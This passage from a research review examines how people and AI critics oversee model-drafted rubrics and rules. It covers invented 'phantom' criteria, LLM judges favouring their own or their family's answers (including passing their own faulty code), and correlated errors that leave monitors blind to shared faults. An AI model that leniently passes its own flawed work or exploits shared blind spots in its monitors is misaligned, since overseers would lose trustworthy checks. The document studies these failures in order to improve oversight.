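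To test the scores, 982 people (685 earlier participants and 297 new ones) ranked three responses for 140 of the prompts: the original favorite, a version rewritten to meet some of the criteria, and a version rewritten only to be clearer and more helpful. When two responses had different scores, an individual preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the group's combined ranking more often, on about 75% of pairs with the full lists and 76% with the short ones. Chance would give 50% on both measures.

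The short lists therefore predict popular choices about as well as the long ones, and the two versions ordered about 90% of the pairs the same way. But two lists can rank three existing responses the same way and still rank a new one differently. Aich and colleagues consider the most important failure to be a rubric that is consistent and readable but measures the wrong thing, and a good prediction score could hide that failure.

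### What merging did to people's words

One prompt in CoVal asks whether universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would help the US economy. Judging by its wording, one of the four criteria in the short list seems to combine three from the full list.

| Criterion | Who reaches a conclusion? |
|---|---|
| From the full list: give arguments for and against, to "allow the user to come to their own analysis and conclusion" | The user |
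| From the full list: give thorough detail on both the positives and negatives "in order to come to its conclusion" | The assistant, if "its" refers to the response |
| From the full list: "stay neutral unless there is overwhelming evidence" either way | The assistant, but only when the evidence is overwhelming |
| Merged: present thorough pros and cons "to let the user form their own conclusion" | The user |

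The merged version is a reasonable summary, and it is supported by participants' dislike of the idea of a one-sided answer. But it settles a question on which the originals differ, and it drops the exception for overwhelming evidence. If researchers later found such evidence, an answer that reported it would satisfy the third criterion but could fail the merged one. The choice is similar to the one between equal and proportionate space.

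The word "its" might also be a slip for "their", in which case the second criterion agrees with the first and the merging lost nothing there. A model can only guess which word was meant, but the person who wrote it could clear this up in a few seconds.

Another merged criterion adds a requirement. In the full list, one criterion requires the assistant to discuss the possibility that the payments reduce people's incentive to work, and to "treat that possibility as a serious consideration". Another is a suggestion to consider a payment that prevents starvation but doesn't cover all of a person's bills, so that there is still a reason to find work. The merged criterion requires a discussion of work incentives, "including how subsistence-level UBI designs can preserve incentives". It drops the requirement to take the risk seriously, and it requires every answer to explain the small payment that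 was only a suggestion before. A careful answer about the risk would fail if it did not mention small payments.

Hitzig and colleagues warn that a model's quirks can affect which criteria it treats as ambiguous, redundant or conflicting. Their safeguards included human review and publishing the full lists. These changes passed the human review, perhaps because the reviewers considered them acceptable, or perhaps because they read the short list without comparing every phrase with the originals. Reviewers would be more likely to catch such changes in an audit if they saw the source criteria next to the merged one, with any dropped exceptions marked.

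### Requirements that nobody asked for

Merging at least starts from people's words. When a model writes criteria from a user's request alone, it has to infer what the user would care about, and the evidence suggests that it often gets this wrong.

*RubricBench*, by Zhang and colleagues, compared model-written criteria with expert-written ones. Seven models acted as judges, choosing between two answers, first with rubrics they had written themselves and then with the experts'. All seven did better with the experts' rubrics, by between 22 and 28 percentage points. Chen and colleagues report the average gain as 27%, but the gain is in percentage points, and the average across the seven judges is closer to 26.

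Using more computing power, either to generate up to 32 rubrics for each request or to have the model refine its rubric repeatedly, did little to close the gap. Gemini 3 Flash scored 75% with only two criteria taken at random from each expert rubric, compared with 58% with a whole rubric of its own.

One user asked, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", without giving an interest rate. The experts' rubric required the response to ask for the missing rate. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic instead, so it rewarded a response that assumed a rate of 3% and penalized the one that asked. A model that drafts sub-rules for honesty could make the same mistake by rewarding precise answers when the honest response is to say what is missing.

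The study probably overstates the gap on ordinary requests, because Zhang and colleagues chose difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. For the experts' rubrics, two people wrote criteria independently, and a senior reviewer combined them and removed anything subjective or unnecessary. A single tired reviewer might not do as well. The study also compared these rubrics with model-written ones that no person had edited, so it doesn't show whether people need to write the criteria or only correct them.

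A poor rubric can be worse than none. Chen and colleagues cite a test in which simple model-written rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 55.6% to 42.9%. However, all seven judges in *RubricBench* did somewhat better with their own rubrics than without any.

The clearest examples of invented requirements come from rubrics for computer-use agents, models that carry out tasks by operating a web browser or other software. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) calls these requirements "phantom criteria". In one task, a user asked an agent to find a live music event in Nashville on Eventbrite and then find songs by the performers on Spotify. A model-written rubric also required ticket information, a link to the event and links to Spotify. The agent scored 5 out of 9 and failed. Without the three invented requirements, the same work scored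 5 out of 6 and passed.

Rosset and colleagues describe such requirements as frequent but don't measure how often they occur. To fix the problem, an expert instructed the model to include only what the task needed and never to grade an agent on information the user hadn't requested. The model still wrote the rubrics, which suggests that people can sometimes control the criteria by giving better instructions to the model that drafts them.

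The researchers then tested whether an AI agent could replace the expert, who had improved the whole grading system over three weeks and 32 experiments. An agent that started without the expert's prompts reached about 70% of the expert's quality in about a day, measured by agreement with human labels. It mostly made small changes, whereas the expert drew general lessons, such as separating minor complaints from serious failures. A second agent started from the expert's best version and improved it further.

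The expert had an advantage, because the people who labeled the agents' work followed the research team's guidelines on what counted as success. Someone who helped decide what the labels meant could be expected to reproduce them better. This still fits the claim that people who set a standard can often apply it to a new case more reliably than a model that has to infer it from examples.

Good examples help a model somewhat. In *RubricRAG* (2026), rubrics that models wrote without seeing any examples matched human-written ones poorly. Even randomly chosen examples improved the match, and examples from similar requests worked best, but the improvement from adding examples alone was modest. A few faithful sub-rules written by people might therefore give a model a useful starting point, but its drafts would still need checking.

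### People write unclear criteria too

The main reply to this position is that people are not reliable drafters either. Participants in CoVal wrote criteria that were vague, ungrammatical or impossible to satisfy. They also disagreed, for example over a prompt from a manager who wanted to avoid hiring women for leadership roles without getting sued. Participants favored both a clear moral objection to discrimination and a neutral tone that did not scold the user, but the short list contains neither. No participant could have resolved the conflict, because the study did not have them weigh one against the other.

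Having experts draft the rules would not eliminate overreach, since the experts in *RubricBench* also added some unnecessary requirements, though fewer than the models did.

People also can't read everything. OpenAI admits that nobody can hold the full set of behaviors, the training process and its consequences in their head. CoVal has about 17 participants for each of its 986 prompts, or roughly 16,500 sets of opinions. At one minute each, a researcher would need about 275 hours to read them all. Reading the opinions of a million participants instead of a thousand would take more than a century of full-time work.

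This reply weakens the claim about knowledge. If people never considered whether "balanced" means equal or proportionate space, they have no existing answer to discover, and asking them produces a new decision. But the claim about authority still holds, because if the principle belongs to them, so does the decision about how to extend it.

However, a person's signature on 400 unread rules would not satisfy that claim. Human control is meaningful only if people understand what they are approving, and they may need a model's help to do so. *Rubricon* recommends that experts always review automatically generated rubrics, and notes that this still takes far less time than writing them from scratch. Experiments with assisted reviewers should test whether people correct a model's draft or simply accept it.

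People also don't have to give every rule the same attention. Suppose a critic checks 400 sub-rules and finds 30 that depend on an open choice, such as whether to give equal or proportionate space. A developer could show all 30 choices to 100 of the people who endorsed the principle, with two answers to illustrate each one. At three minutes per choice, each person would need an hour and a half. OpenAI's participants reviewed up to 20 prompts each, so this is not an unreasonable request.

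A majority vote would not settle every choice fairly. CoVal's short lists often reflect the dominant views among its participants, and a vote on the final wording could do the same. The developer would have to report how divided people were and decide in advance what to do when a minority objected strongly. OpenAI suggests that some disagreements may call for several sets of default rules, because no single default will satisfy everyone.

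The critic would also have considerable influence over what people get to decide. If it failed to flag a rule that depended on an open choice, the drafting model's reading would stand without anyone having chosen it. To find out how often this happens, the developer could add a random sample of the other 370 rules to the ones people review.

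## Is same-family favor a bias or a sign of poor judgment?

A model that ranks its own answer first may have written the best one. Or it may be guessing because it can't tell which of two answers to a hard question is right. Researchers disagree about how much favoritism remains after accounting for both possibilities.

Each explanation calls for a different response from the developer. Suppose a critic finds no fault in any of ten sub-rules that its own model family drafted. If all ten are faithful, nothing needs fixing. If some overreach, and the critic would miss the same overreach in anyone's rules, the developer needs a better critic, which could come from the same company. If the critic catches that overreach in other families' rules but not in its own family's, a stronger model from the same family may not help, and the developer should try a critic from another family.

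### When a model is right to prefer itself

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used tasks with checkable answers to find out when a model's preference for its own answers is justified. Eleven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models answered questions in mathematics, general knowledge and programming, then judged their answers against those of seven other models. The researchers scored the judges only on pairs in which exactly one answer was correct.

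Models that did better on a task preferred their own answers more often, and were more often right to do so. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own solution to a mathematics problem, that solution was correct 97% of the time. But when its own solution was the wrong one, the model still preferred that solution 86% of the time.

Both figures can be true because strong models are rarely wrong. Suppose a model is right in 95 of 100 pairs and votes for itself in all 95, as well as in four of the five pairs where it is wrong. Then 95 of its 99 votes for itself are correct, or 96%, yet it has missed four of its five mistakes. An audit depends on how a checker votes in cases like those five, because it has to catch the faulty sub-rules.

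The 86% doesn't prove favoritism, though. A model that solved a problem incorrectly has probably misunderstood it, and might have voted for a wrong solution no matter which model wrote it.

### Replacing the judge's answer with someone else's

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. They took a question where the judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer, and recorded how likely the judge was to vote for its own. Then they replaced the judge's answer with one from another model that had also lost to the reference, and had the judge vote again. The question was just as hard, but the judge no longer had an answer of its own to favor.

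Write s(x, A, R) for the probability that the judge votes for answer A over the reference R on question x. If J is the judge's own answer and K is the substitute, then:

self-preference = average over questions of [s(x, J, R) − s(x, K, R)]

Here is an invented example with three questions.

| Question | Support for its own wrong answer | Support for the substitute | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
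| 1 | 60% | 55% | 5 points |
| 2 | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 0 points |
| Average | 50% | 45% | 5 points |

This judge backs its own wrong answers 50% of the time and other models' wrong answers 45% of the time, so only 5 of the 50 points are self-preference. Without the substitutes, a researcher would have only the 50% figure to report.

A substitute could be better or worse than the answer it replaces, even if both lost to the reference. Roytburg and colleagues checked for this. The models that supplied substitutes had overall success rates close to the judges' own, and leaving out substitutes from the judge's family barely changed the results. The results were also similar, though less precise, when the substitute gave the same wrong answer as the judge. That check matters because a judge that rates a wrong answer as correct should support it whichever model wrote it.

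### What the 89.6% figure measures

The researchers applied this control to four earlier studies, including those by Chen, Wei and colleagues and by Panickssery and colleagues. They describe their best-known result, 89.6%, in two ways. In the introduction, it is the average share of measured self-preference that comes from the judge's uncertainty. In the abstract, it can be read as the share of results that stay statistically significant, which would mean nearly the opposite.

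Their main results table supports the introduction. It covers 54 experiments, each with one judge on one set of questions, and gives the percentage by which the control reduced that judge's score. The unweighted average reduction is 89.6% without the four experiments on news summaries and about 94% with them.

Most of what the control removed was ordinary error, so the result does not mean that nine-tenths of a known bias was false. The starting score is the judge's average support for its own worse answers, and a judge that chose at random would score 50% without any bias. The average reduction also includes reductions of more than 100%, from judges that supported the substitutes more than their own answers.

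Even with the control, the judge favored its own wrong answers by a statistically significant margin in 28 of the 54 experiments. Across those 28, the margin averaged about 10 percentage points and ranged from 1 to 23. In 21 other experiments, the margin was zero or negative. The control therefore greatly weakens the case for a general bias, but leaves a substantial case for bias in particular judges on particular tasks.

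The largest negative results came from the news summaries on which Panickssery and colleagues had reported self-preference. GPT-4 supported its own weaker summaries 18 to 23 points less than it supported the substitutes. The substitutes came from newer models, such as DeepSeek-V3, and may have been better even though they also lost to the reference. Two losing summaries can't be matched exactly, as two wrong answers in mathematics can.

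### Guessing in small models, favoritism in large ones

Comparing a judge with outside judges can also separate quality from favoritism. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) took the share of comparisons that a judge awarded to its own answers and subtracted the share that three unrelated models awarded them. The three models' combined verdict, which the paper calls a gold judgment, agreed with people on 74 of 100 pairs, so it is a useful but far from perfect reference.

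One of their results shows why a gold judgment is necessary as a reference. Qwen2.5-72B gave itself a 52.3% win rate against Llama 3.1 70B, while the gold judgment gave it 54.5%, so if anything Qwen underrated its own answers. Comparing Qwen's judgment only with Llama's, which gave Qwen 50%, would have suggested mild favoritism.

By this measure, bias shrank as models grew. The smallest Qwen model, with half a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), overrated itself by 41.7 points, while a model with 14 billion overrated itself by only 2.1. Chen, Wang and colleagues suggest that developers use larger models as judges. But a weak model that guesses will pick itself as the winner in about half of its comparisons. If it deserves to win only a tenth of them, it overrates itself by 40 points without any favoritism.

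Roytburg and colleagues reused the data from this study, and their control suggests that the small models were guessing. The table shows how Qwen judges treated answers that had lost to Llama 3.1 70B. The figures for substitutes come from subtraction.

| Judge | Support for its own losing answers | Support for substitutes | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 points |
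| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48.7% | 49.1% | −0.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.8% | 32.5% | 3.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.9% | 15.7% | 9.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3% | 10.4% | 11.9 points |

Larger judges make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of their remaining mistakes look like favoritism. Self-preference accounts for about half of the 32-billion-parameter model's support for its own losing answers. That model is still a much better judge than the smallest one, which is fair only because it can't tell the answers apart. A developer choosing between the two should use the larger one, then check whether an equally strong model from another family would do better.

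The same trend appears among Qwen judges on general knowledge questions, where self-preference rises from 3 points for the 3-billion-parameter model to 19 for the largest. This trend may help explain the results for GPT-5, which is much stronger than any judge in this study. When Pombal and colleagues controlled for difficulty, GPT-5 still passed its own faulty code far more often than other models', although most of the effect disappeared for GPT-oss-120B on the hardest answers. But self-preference doesn't depend on size alone. Llama 3.3 70B favored its own wrong answers by 23 points on general knowledge but showed no self-preference in mathematics.

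### Judges that mark themselves down

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) did not find that most judges chose their own answer when two answers were equally good. Most judges should do so if self-preference is a general feature of language models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored answers to 100 everyday requests, and the researchers paired answers whose scores differed by no more than a quarter of a point out of ten. Twenty other models then judged each pair in both orders.

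Eight models favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in both presentation orders 74% of the time, against a baseline of 43% for answers by other models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own only 19% of the time, against a baseline of 42%. Pombal and colleagues had found the same Claude model lenient toward its own code, so a judge's bias on one task does not reliably predict its bias on another.

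The researchers also tested whether each model could recognize the better answer when the gap was large. Thirteen of the 20 did so at least 80% of the time. Of those thirteen, six clearly favored themselves, four clearly favored others, and three were roughly neutral, so a model could judge well and still be biased. Ansari and colleagues likewise found that self-preference on medical questions did not correspond to the quality of a model's answers.

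"Equally good" here means equally good according to GPT-5 and Gemini. If LongCat favors brevity more than they do and also writes briefly, it will choose its own answers without recognizing them. The baseline can't fully remove the effect of such general preferences, although it is meant to. It counts how often a judge chooses one designated answer from a pair by other models. Since either answer may be the designated one, a preference for brevity cancels out in this count. The baseline mainly corrects for a judge that chooses differently when the order of the answers changes.

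### Favor toward relatives

Most of these studies compare how a judge treats its own answers with how it treats other models' answers. *Who Judges Matters* instead tests whether judges favor answers from other models in their own family, using judges and writers from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families.

The study shows that a model family can look like a biased judge because it writes strong answers. Qwen judges supported Qwen answers 16 points more than they supported other families' answers, while Yi judges showed no preference for Yi answers, but Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst. A fairer test compares different judges' support for the same answers. Qwen answers received 62.0% support from Qwen judges and 54.4% from other judges, a difference of 7.6 points. Yi answers received 49.7% from Yi judges and 42.1% from other judges, also a difference of 7.6 points.

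Judges from all four families favored their own family's answers, by margins ranging from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. The effect did not shrink when the researchers controlled for human opinions of the same answers. Much of it seems to come from familiarity, since text from the same family was about twice as predictable to the judges, per word, and controlling for this reduced the effect by 61%.

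These differences are real but modest. On this test, unreliable judgment was a larger problem than same-family favor. The same judges changed their verdicts in 55% of pairs when the two answers swapped places.

### Telling a judge who wrote the text

Some favoritism may depend on whether a judge believes the text is its own. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models each choose 20 story elements, such as events and characters, from a fixed list of 200 and then rate one another's choices. Every model chose from the same sentences, so no judge could recognize its own phrasing.

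Seven of the ten judges gave their own choices higher average ratings. That difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for how good each set of choices was and how strict each judge was, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores.

The judges were then told, sometimes falsely, that a set was "your own selection" or came from "another language model". The label alone moved ratings by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, while the true source made no difference. All ten judges rated choices higher when these were labeled as their own. For Claude Opus 4.7, the effect came from higher ratings for work labeled as its own. For GPT-5.5, it came from lower ratings for work labeled as another model's.

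The labels also affected the judges' ratings of full research proposals, though the effect was smaller and not always favorable. Proposals labeled as the judge's own scored higher for novelty but slightly lower for feasibility. A developer can easily avoid this problem by not telling a critic who drafted the sub-rules. That won't remove every bias, since the judges in the medical study favored their own answers even without labels.

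A model might also defend its draft when someone proposes a correction. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) tested this with drafts that broke a simple instruction, such as to write everything in capital letters. A program confirmed that each draft broke the instruction and that a small edit fixed it. The model that had written the draft then decided, in the same conversation, whether to accept the edit. A model from another family judged the same edit in a new conversation.

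Authors rejected 15.3% of the valid fixes, and the other models rejected 20.4%. With only 85 drafts, the difference could be due to chance. The other models' rejection rates also ranged from 9% to 44% depending on whose drafts they saw, so the comparison can't rule out a small bias. When authors did reject a fix, nearly all the reasons they gave were flaws in the fix. For example, one objected that adding a required name to a limerick would spoil the rhyme.

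The models in this test were not the strongest available, and the instructions left little room for interpretation. Still, the result suggests that a drafter might accept a correction to its sub-rule once someone else has found the fault. If so, using a critic from the drafter's own family would be a problem mainly for finding faults, and a developer could let the original drafter repair them.

### Remedies for poor judgment and for bias

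Asking a judge to reason before it votes seems to reduce errors more reliably than it reduces favoritism. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that reasoning made models less likely to back their own wrong answers in mathematics and general knowledge. When Roytburg and colleagues used matched answers as a control, reasoning had mixed effects on self-preference and often increased it in Qwen models. One explanation for both findings is that reasoning helps a judge recognize wrong answers in general, which lowers the self-preference score measured without the control, but may not reduce the extra support the judge gives its own.

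Splitting the decision into parts looks more promising. Yang, Hu and colleagues had four biased judges choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, with the majority deciding. This reduced their bias by 31.5% on average. A critic that separately checks when a sub-rule applies and what it requires already splits the decision in a similar way, but nobody has measured whether that makes it less biased.

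Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in one style to try to remove the judge's cues. The bias of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 points to 7.2, and that of the 70-billion-parameter version fell from 3.3 to 1.4. The remaining bias may come from the content. Rewriting is also riskier for rules than for chat answers. Changing "may" to "should" in a sub-rule changes what it requires, so the critic could end up checking a different rule from the one the developer plans to use.

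### Finding out which fault a critic has

A critic that passes a bad sub-rule does the same harm whether the cause is bias or poor judgment. The cause matters only for choosing a remedy, and a developer could identify it by adapting the matched-answer control. In a hypothetical test, two model families draft sub-rules for the same principles. Reviewers pick 50 faulty sub-rules from each family, matched by type of error and how obvious the error is, and a critic from the first family checks all 100.

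| Invented result | Faults missed in its own family's rules | Faults missed in the other family's rules | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic 1 | 20 of 50 | 18 of 50 | A better critic from any family |
| Critic 2 | 20 of 50 | 4 of 50 | A critic from another family |

A developer who tested only the first column would see no difference between these critics. Switching to a critic from another family that is no better would do little to fix Critic 1's misses, and might make them worse.

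The test should use faults that the drafting models made themselves. If reviewers inserted the faults, the test would show whether the critic is lenient toward its family's style, but not whether it shares its family's misreadings.

Judges may well be especially uncertain about fidelity, because broad principles leave so much unspecified. This is an inference, but Roytburg and colleagues provide some support for it. They found that judges were about as uncertain about other models' wrong answers as about their own, so the uncertainty seems to come from the question rather than from who wrote the answer. If sub-rules are hard in the same way, most of a critic's misses will come from poor judgment, and the critic's model family will matter less than the objection to same-family checking implies.

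But the same study gives a reason to take the objection seriously. Matching the answers removed about 99% of the apparent self-preference in mathematics, 79% on open-ended requests and 68% on questions designed to test truthfulness. The news summaries don't fit this pattern, and neither does general knowledge, where several judges still favored themselves even though clear answers exist. Still, a critic could be both less certain and more biased on questions of fidelity than on mathematics.

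Before relying on a critic, a developer could have it draft sub-rules for a few principles whose meaning people already agree on. Chen, Wei and colleagues recommend testing a judge on the task it will judge, because models that do a task well usually judge it well, and they suggest concentrating human review where the model is weak. If a critic's own sub-rules on political balance overreach, people should check that topic closely, whatever the critic reports.

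The matched test has a serious limitation because it detects favoritism only in mistakes that a critic makes more often about its own family's work. If models from every company have learned to read "balanced" as "cautious", a critic will fail to flag the refusal rule whichever model drafted it, and the test will show no bias.

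## Does a critic from another family make different mistakes?

The usual remedy for same-family checking is to have another company's model check the draft. This helps only if that model finds faults that a critic from the drafter's own family would miss. If both critics misread a bad rule in the same way, the reviewer will get two clean reports on it.

### Counting the faults that both critics miss

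Suppose a draft contains 100 faulty sub-rules, and one critic from the drafter's model family and one from another family each miss 40 of them. If their misses are unrelated, the second critic will miss 40% of the 40 that the first missed, which is 16.

| Unrelated misses (invented) | Outside critic finds the fault | Outside critic misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Same-family critic finds the fault | 36 | 24 |
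| Same-family critic misses it | 24 | 16 |

If the two critics tend to misread the same rules, the table could look like this instead.

| Overlapping misses (invented) | Outside critic finds the fault | Outside critic misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Same-family critic finds the fault | 52 | 8 |
| Same-family critic misses it | 8 | 32 |

Each critic alone finds 60 faults in both cases, so replacing one with the other gains nothing. Together they find 84 in the first case and 68 in the second. A developer benefits by running both, or by finding an outside critic that misses fewer of this drafter's faults.

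Overlapping misses can also make a draft look cleaner than it is. Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in a second. A developer could estimate the total number of faults the same way, by multiplying the numbers two critics found and dividing by the number both found. Suppose a draft has 100 faults and each critic finds 60. With unrelated misses, both find 36 of the same faults, and the estimate is 60 × 60 ÷ 36, or 100. With overlapping misses, if both find 52 of the same faults, the estimate is about 69. The developer has already found 68 faults and would conclude that one was left, when there are 32.

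### Measuring shared mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure called error consistency, which anyone can calculate from tables like these:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Two critics agree on a fault when both find it or both miss it. If each independently found 60% of the faults, they would agree on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52% of them. The critics in the first table agree on 52, so their error consistency is 0. Those in the second table agree on 84, so theirs is (0.84 − 0.52) ÷ 0.48, or about 0.67.

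Error consistency counts two models as agreeing when they give different wrong answers. Goel and colleagues' measure, CAPA, counts that as a disagreement and also uses the probability each model gives to each option. Suppose two models each put 70% of their probability on the right answer to questions with four options. Their expected agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 for choosing the right answer, plus 0.3 × 0.3 ÷ 3 for choosing the same wrong one, which comes to 0.52. If they agree with probability 0.76, their CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) = 0.5.

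The researchers had nine models judge free-form answers from 39 models to difficult exam questions, without an answer key. They used multiple-choice versions of the same questions to measure how similar the models' mistakes were. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions (51% to 41%).

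They also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. The more capable the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped, and harder questions explained little of the trend. This weakens the case for pairing the best models from two companies. However, the evidence comes from multiple-choice tests of models that are now old.

### Agreeing on the wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, the average was 60%, compared with 33% expected by chance. On a larger leaderboard of 349 models, it was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so careful people would probably share some mistakes too.

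The effect of sharing a company differed between the two leaderboards. On HELM, two models from the same company chose the same wrong answer only about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs of similar accuracy. Making one model more accurate by one standard deviation had a larger effect, of 5 to 6 points. On the larger leaderboard, sharing a company added almost 7 points and sharing an architecture almost 8, while accuracy mattered less. Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

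They also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, which is a matter of judgment, as fidelity often is. The models tended to differ from human ratings in the same direction, with a correlation of about 0.65, and coming from the same company made no clear difference. That correlation is probably too high, because an odd human rating makes every model look wrong in the same way.

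Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the answer key for grading the other models. This judge marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake, so it overrated weaker models, especially those from its own company. A critic that checks a sub-rule against the one it would have written could fail in the same way.

### How many opinions does a panel provide?

In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) made an early case for mixing model families. Their panel of three small models from Cohere, Anthropic and OpenAI checked whether answers to factual questions matched a reference answer. On all three sets of questions, the panel agreed with people more closely than GPT-4 did, at about an eighth of the cost. It also reduced the advantage models had when judging their own answers.

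The mix of families may not explain the panel's closer agreement with people. On one set, the panel's agreement with people was 0.76, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.63 for GPT-4. But Claude 3 Haiku alone scored 0.75, and GPT-4 rose to 0.73 when the researchers told it not to overthink. Most of the panel's lead on that set therefore seems to come from judges and instructions that suited the task.

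A larger panel shows how little independence different companies may provide. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families pairs of sentences and asked whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A critic that checks a sub-rule against its principle faces a similar question. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli estimated the panel's number of independent votes with a standard formula:

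effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ (phi) is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 9 ÷ 4.13, or about 2.2 votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. Independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When all nine gave the same answer, that answer was wrong 9% of the time.

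The correlation was about 0.44 for judges from the same family and 0.39 for judges from different families. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are from different families. The gap between same-family and other pairs was about twice as large when the judges chose between chatbot answers, so family may matter more on some tasks.

These correlations allow a rough estimate of how many faults critics would miss in an audit. Kohli's judges were wrong about 32% of the time on average. If critics missed faults at that rate and with the same correlations, one critic would miss 32 of 100 faults. A second critic from the same family would also miss about 20 of those 32, and one from another family would miss about 19. If their errors were unrelated, both would miss only 11. By this estimate, a second critic is well worth adding, but its family makes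 almost no difference.

The estimate doesn't account for favoritism, because none of the judges had written the sentences. In an audit, a critic from the drafter's family might also be lenient toward the draft. An outside critic could avoid that even if it misunderstood the same principles. Kohli's answer key is debatable where people were divided, because a judge that sided with a large minority was marked wrong. But even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges provided only about 2.7 effective votes.

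Adding more judges helps little. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges were worth only about two independent votes on similar questions. Changing the mix of judges worked better. In panels of five or seven, replacing one or two of the most accurate judges with weaker ones made the panel's errors more varied and its majority verdict slightly more accurate, because the strong judges had been making the same errors. A developer choosing a second critic should therefore test which candidate finds the faults that the first one misses, even if that candidate scores lower overall.

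### A shared taste for model-written text

Models from different companies can also share preferences. In a 2025 experiment, Laurito and colleagues had five models choose between two descriptions of the same product, scientific paper or film, one written by a person and the other by one of the five models. Each of the five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones between 77% and 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time.

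Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalyzed the 21,828 valid choices to see whether models also favored their own descriptions. The analysis divides each result into parts:

share choosing the model's text = average + writer effect + chooser effect + γ (if the chooser wrote it)

The writer effect is large when every chooser favors a model's descriptions, and the chooser effect is large when a model favors text by any model. The term γ measures any further preference a model shows for its own work. Across the three kinds of description, γ was 1.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6), which is indistinguishable from zero and much smaller than the models' shared preference for model-written text. For example, the models chose GPT-4's product descriptions at least 41 percentage points more often than people did.

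The experiment was large enough to rule out a big effect but not a small one. It had a 97% chance of detecting an own-model premium of 5 points and an 80% chance of detecting one of 3.4 points. For the film summaries, γ was 5.4 points, but the chance of detecting a true effect of 5 points was only 42%, so it is unclear whether the effect is real.

The five models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B, all from 2024 or earlier. Newer models might behave differently, especially since Roytburg and colleagues found more self-preference in larger Qwen judges. Żatuchin also declares a business interest as head of a company that measures how AI systems describe brands. Whether models share the same taste affects that business, but anyone can recalculate the results from the public data.

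If critics share this preference, they may criticize a model-drafted sub-rule less harshly than one a person wrote, whichever company's critic the developer uses. A reviewer who rewrites a model's sub-rule might then get more complaints about the new version than about the original. None of these experiments tested this with rules.

Żatuchin's reanalysis of another study, by Tan and colleagues, gives a different result. Four models answered questions using two passages, one retrieved from a collection and one written by a model. The models favored passages they had written themselves, but the evidence is weak because there were only four of them. A model's own passage repeats claims the model would make anyway, so the models may have favored the content rather than their own prose. A drafted sub-rule is more like that passage than like a product description, because it contains the drafter's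 interpretation of the principle.

### Where families do differ

A family preference may be easier to see when models wrote both texts, because a general liking for model-written text can't favor either one. *Who Judges Matters* compares such texts, and the judges' extra support for their own family's answers averaged 6.7 points. That may be an underestimate, because the researchers scored a pair as a tie if the judge changed its choice when the two answers swapped places, which erases any family preference in that pair. The average was 21 points among pairs where the judge's choice held, but those pairs came disproportionately from the steadier judges, so 21 is not a better estimate for the whole panel.

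Even a modest preference can change results. When one judge on a panel shared a family with one of the two writers, 18.5% of the outcomes differed from those of a balanced panel. The study covers older open models answering everyday requests in English, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be for current commercial models or for judging rules.

Families may also differ in what they look for. *Learning to judge* (2026) introduces GER-Eval, a test in which models write their own scoring criteria and then apply them. The models applied their criteria fairly reliably, though less so on tasks that depended on facts. Chen and colleagues report in their survey of rubrics that the criteria were consistent within a model but diverged between models. An outside critic might therefore object to a sub-rule because the critic's criteria for a good rule differ from the drafter's. Such objections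 could reveal an assumption shared across the drafter's family, but they could also add to the false alarms.

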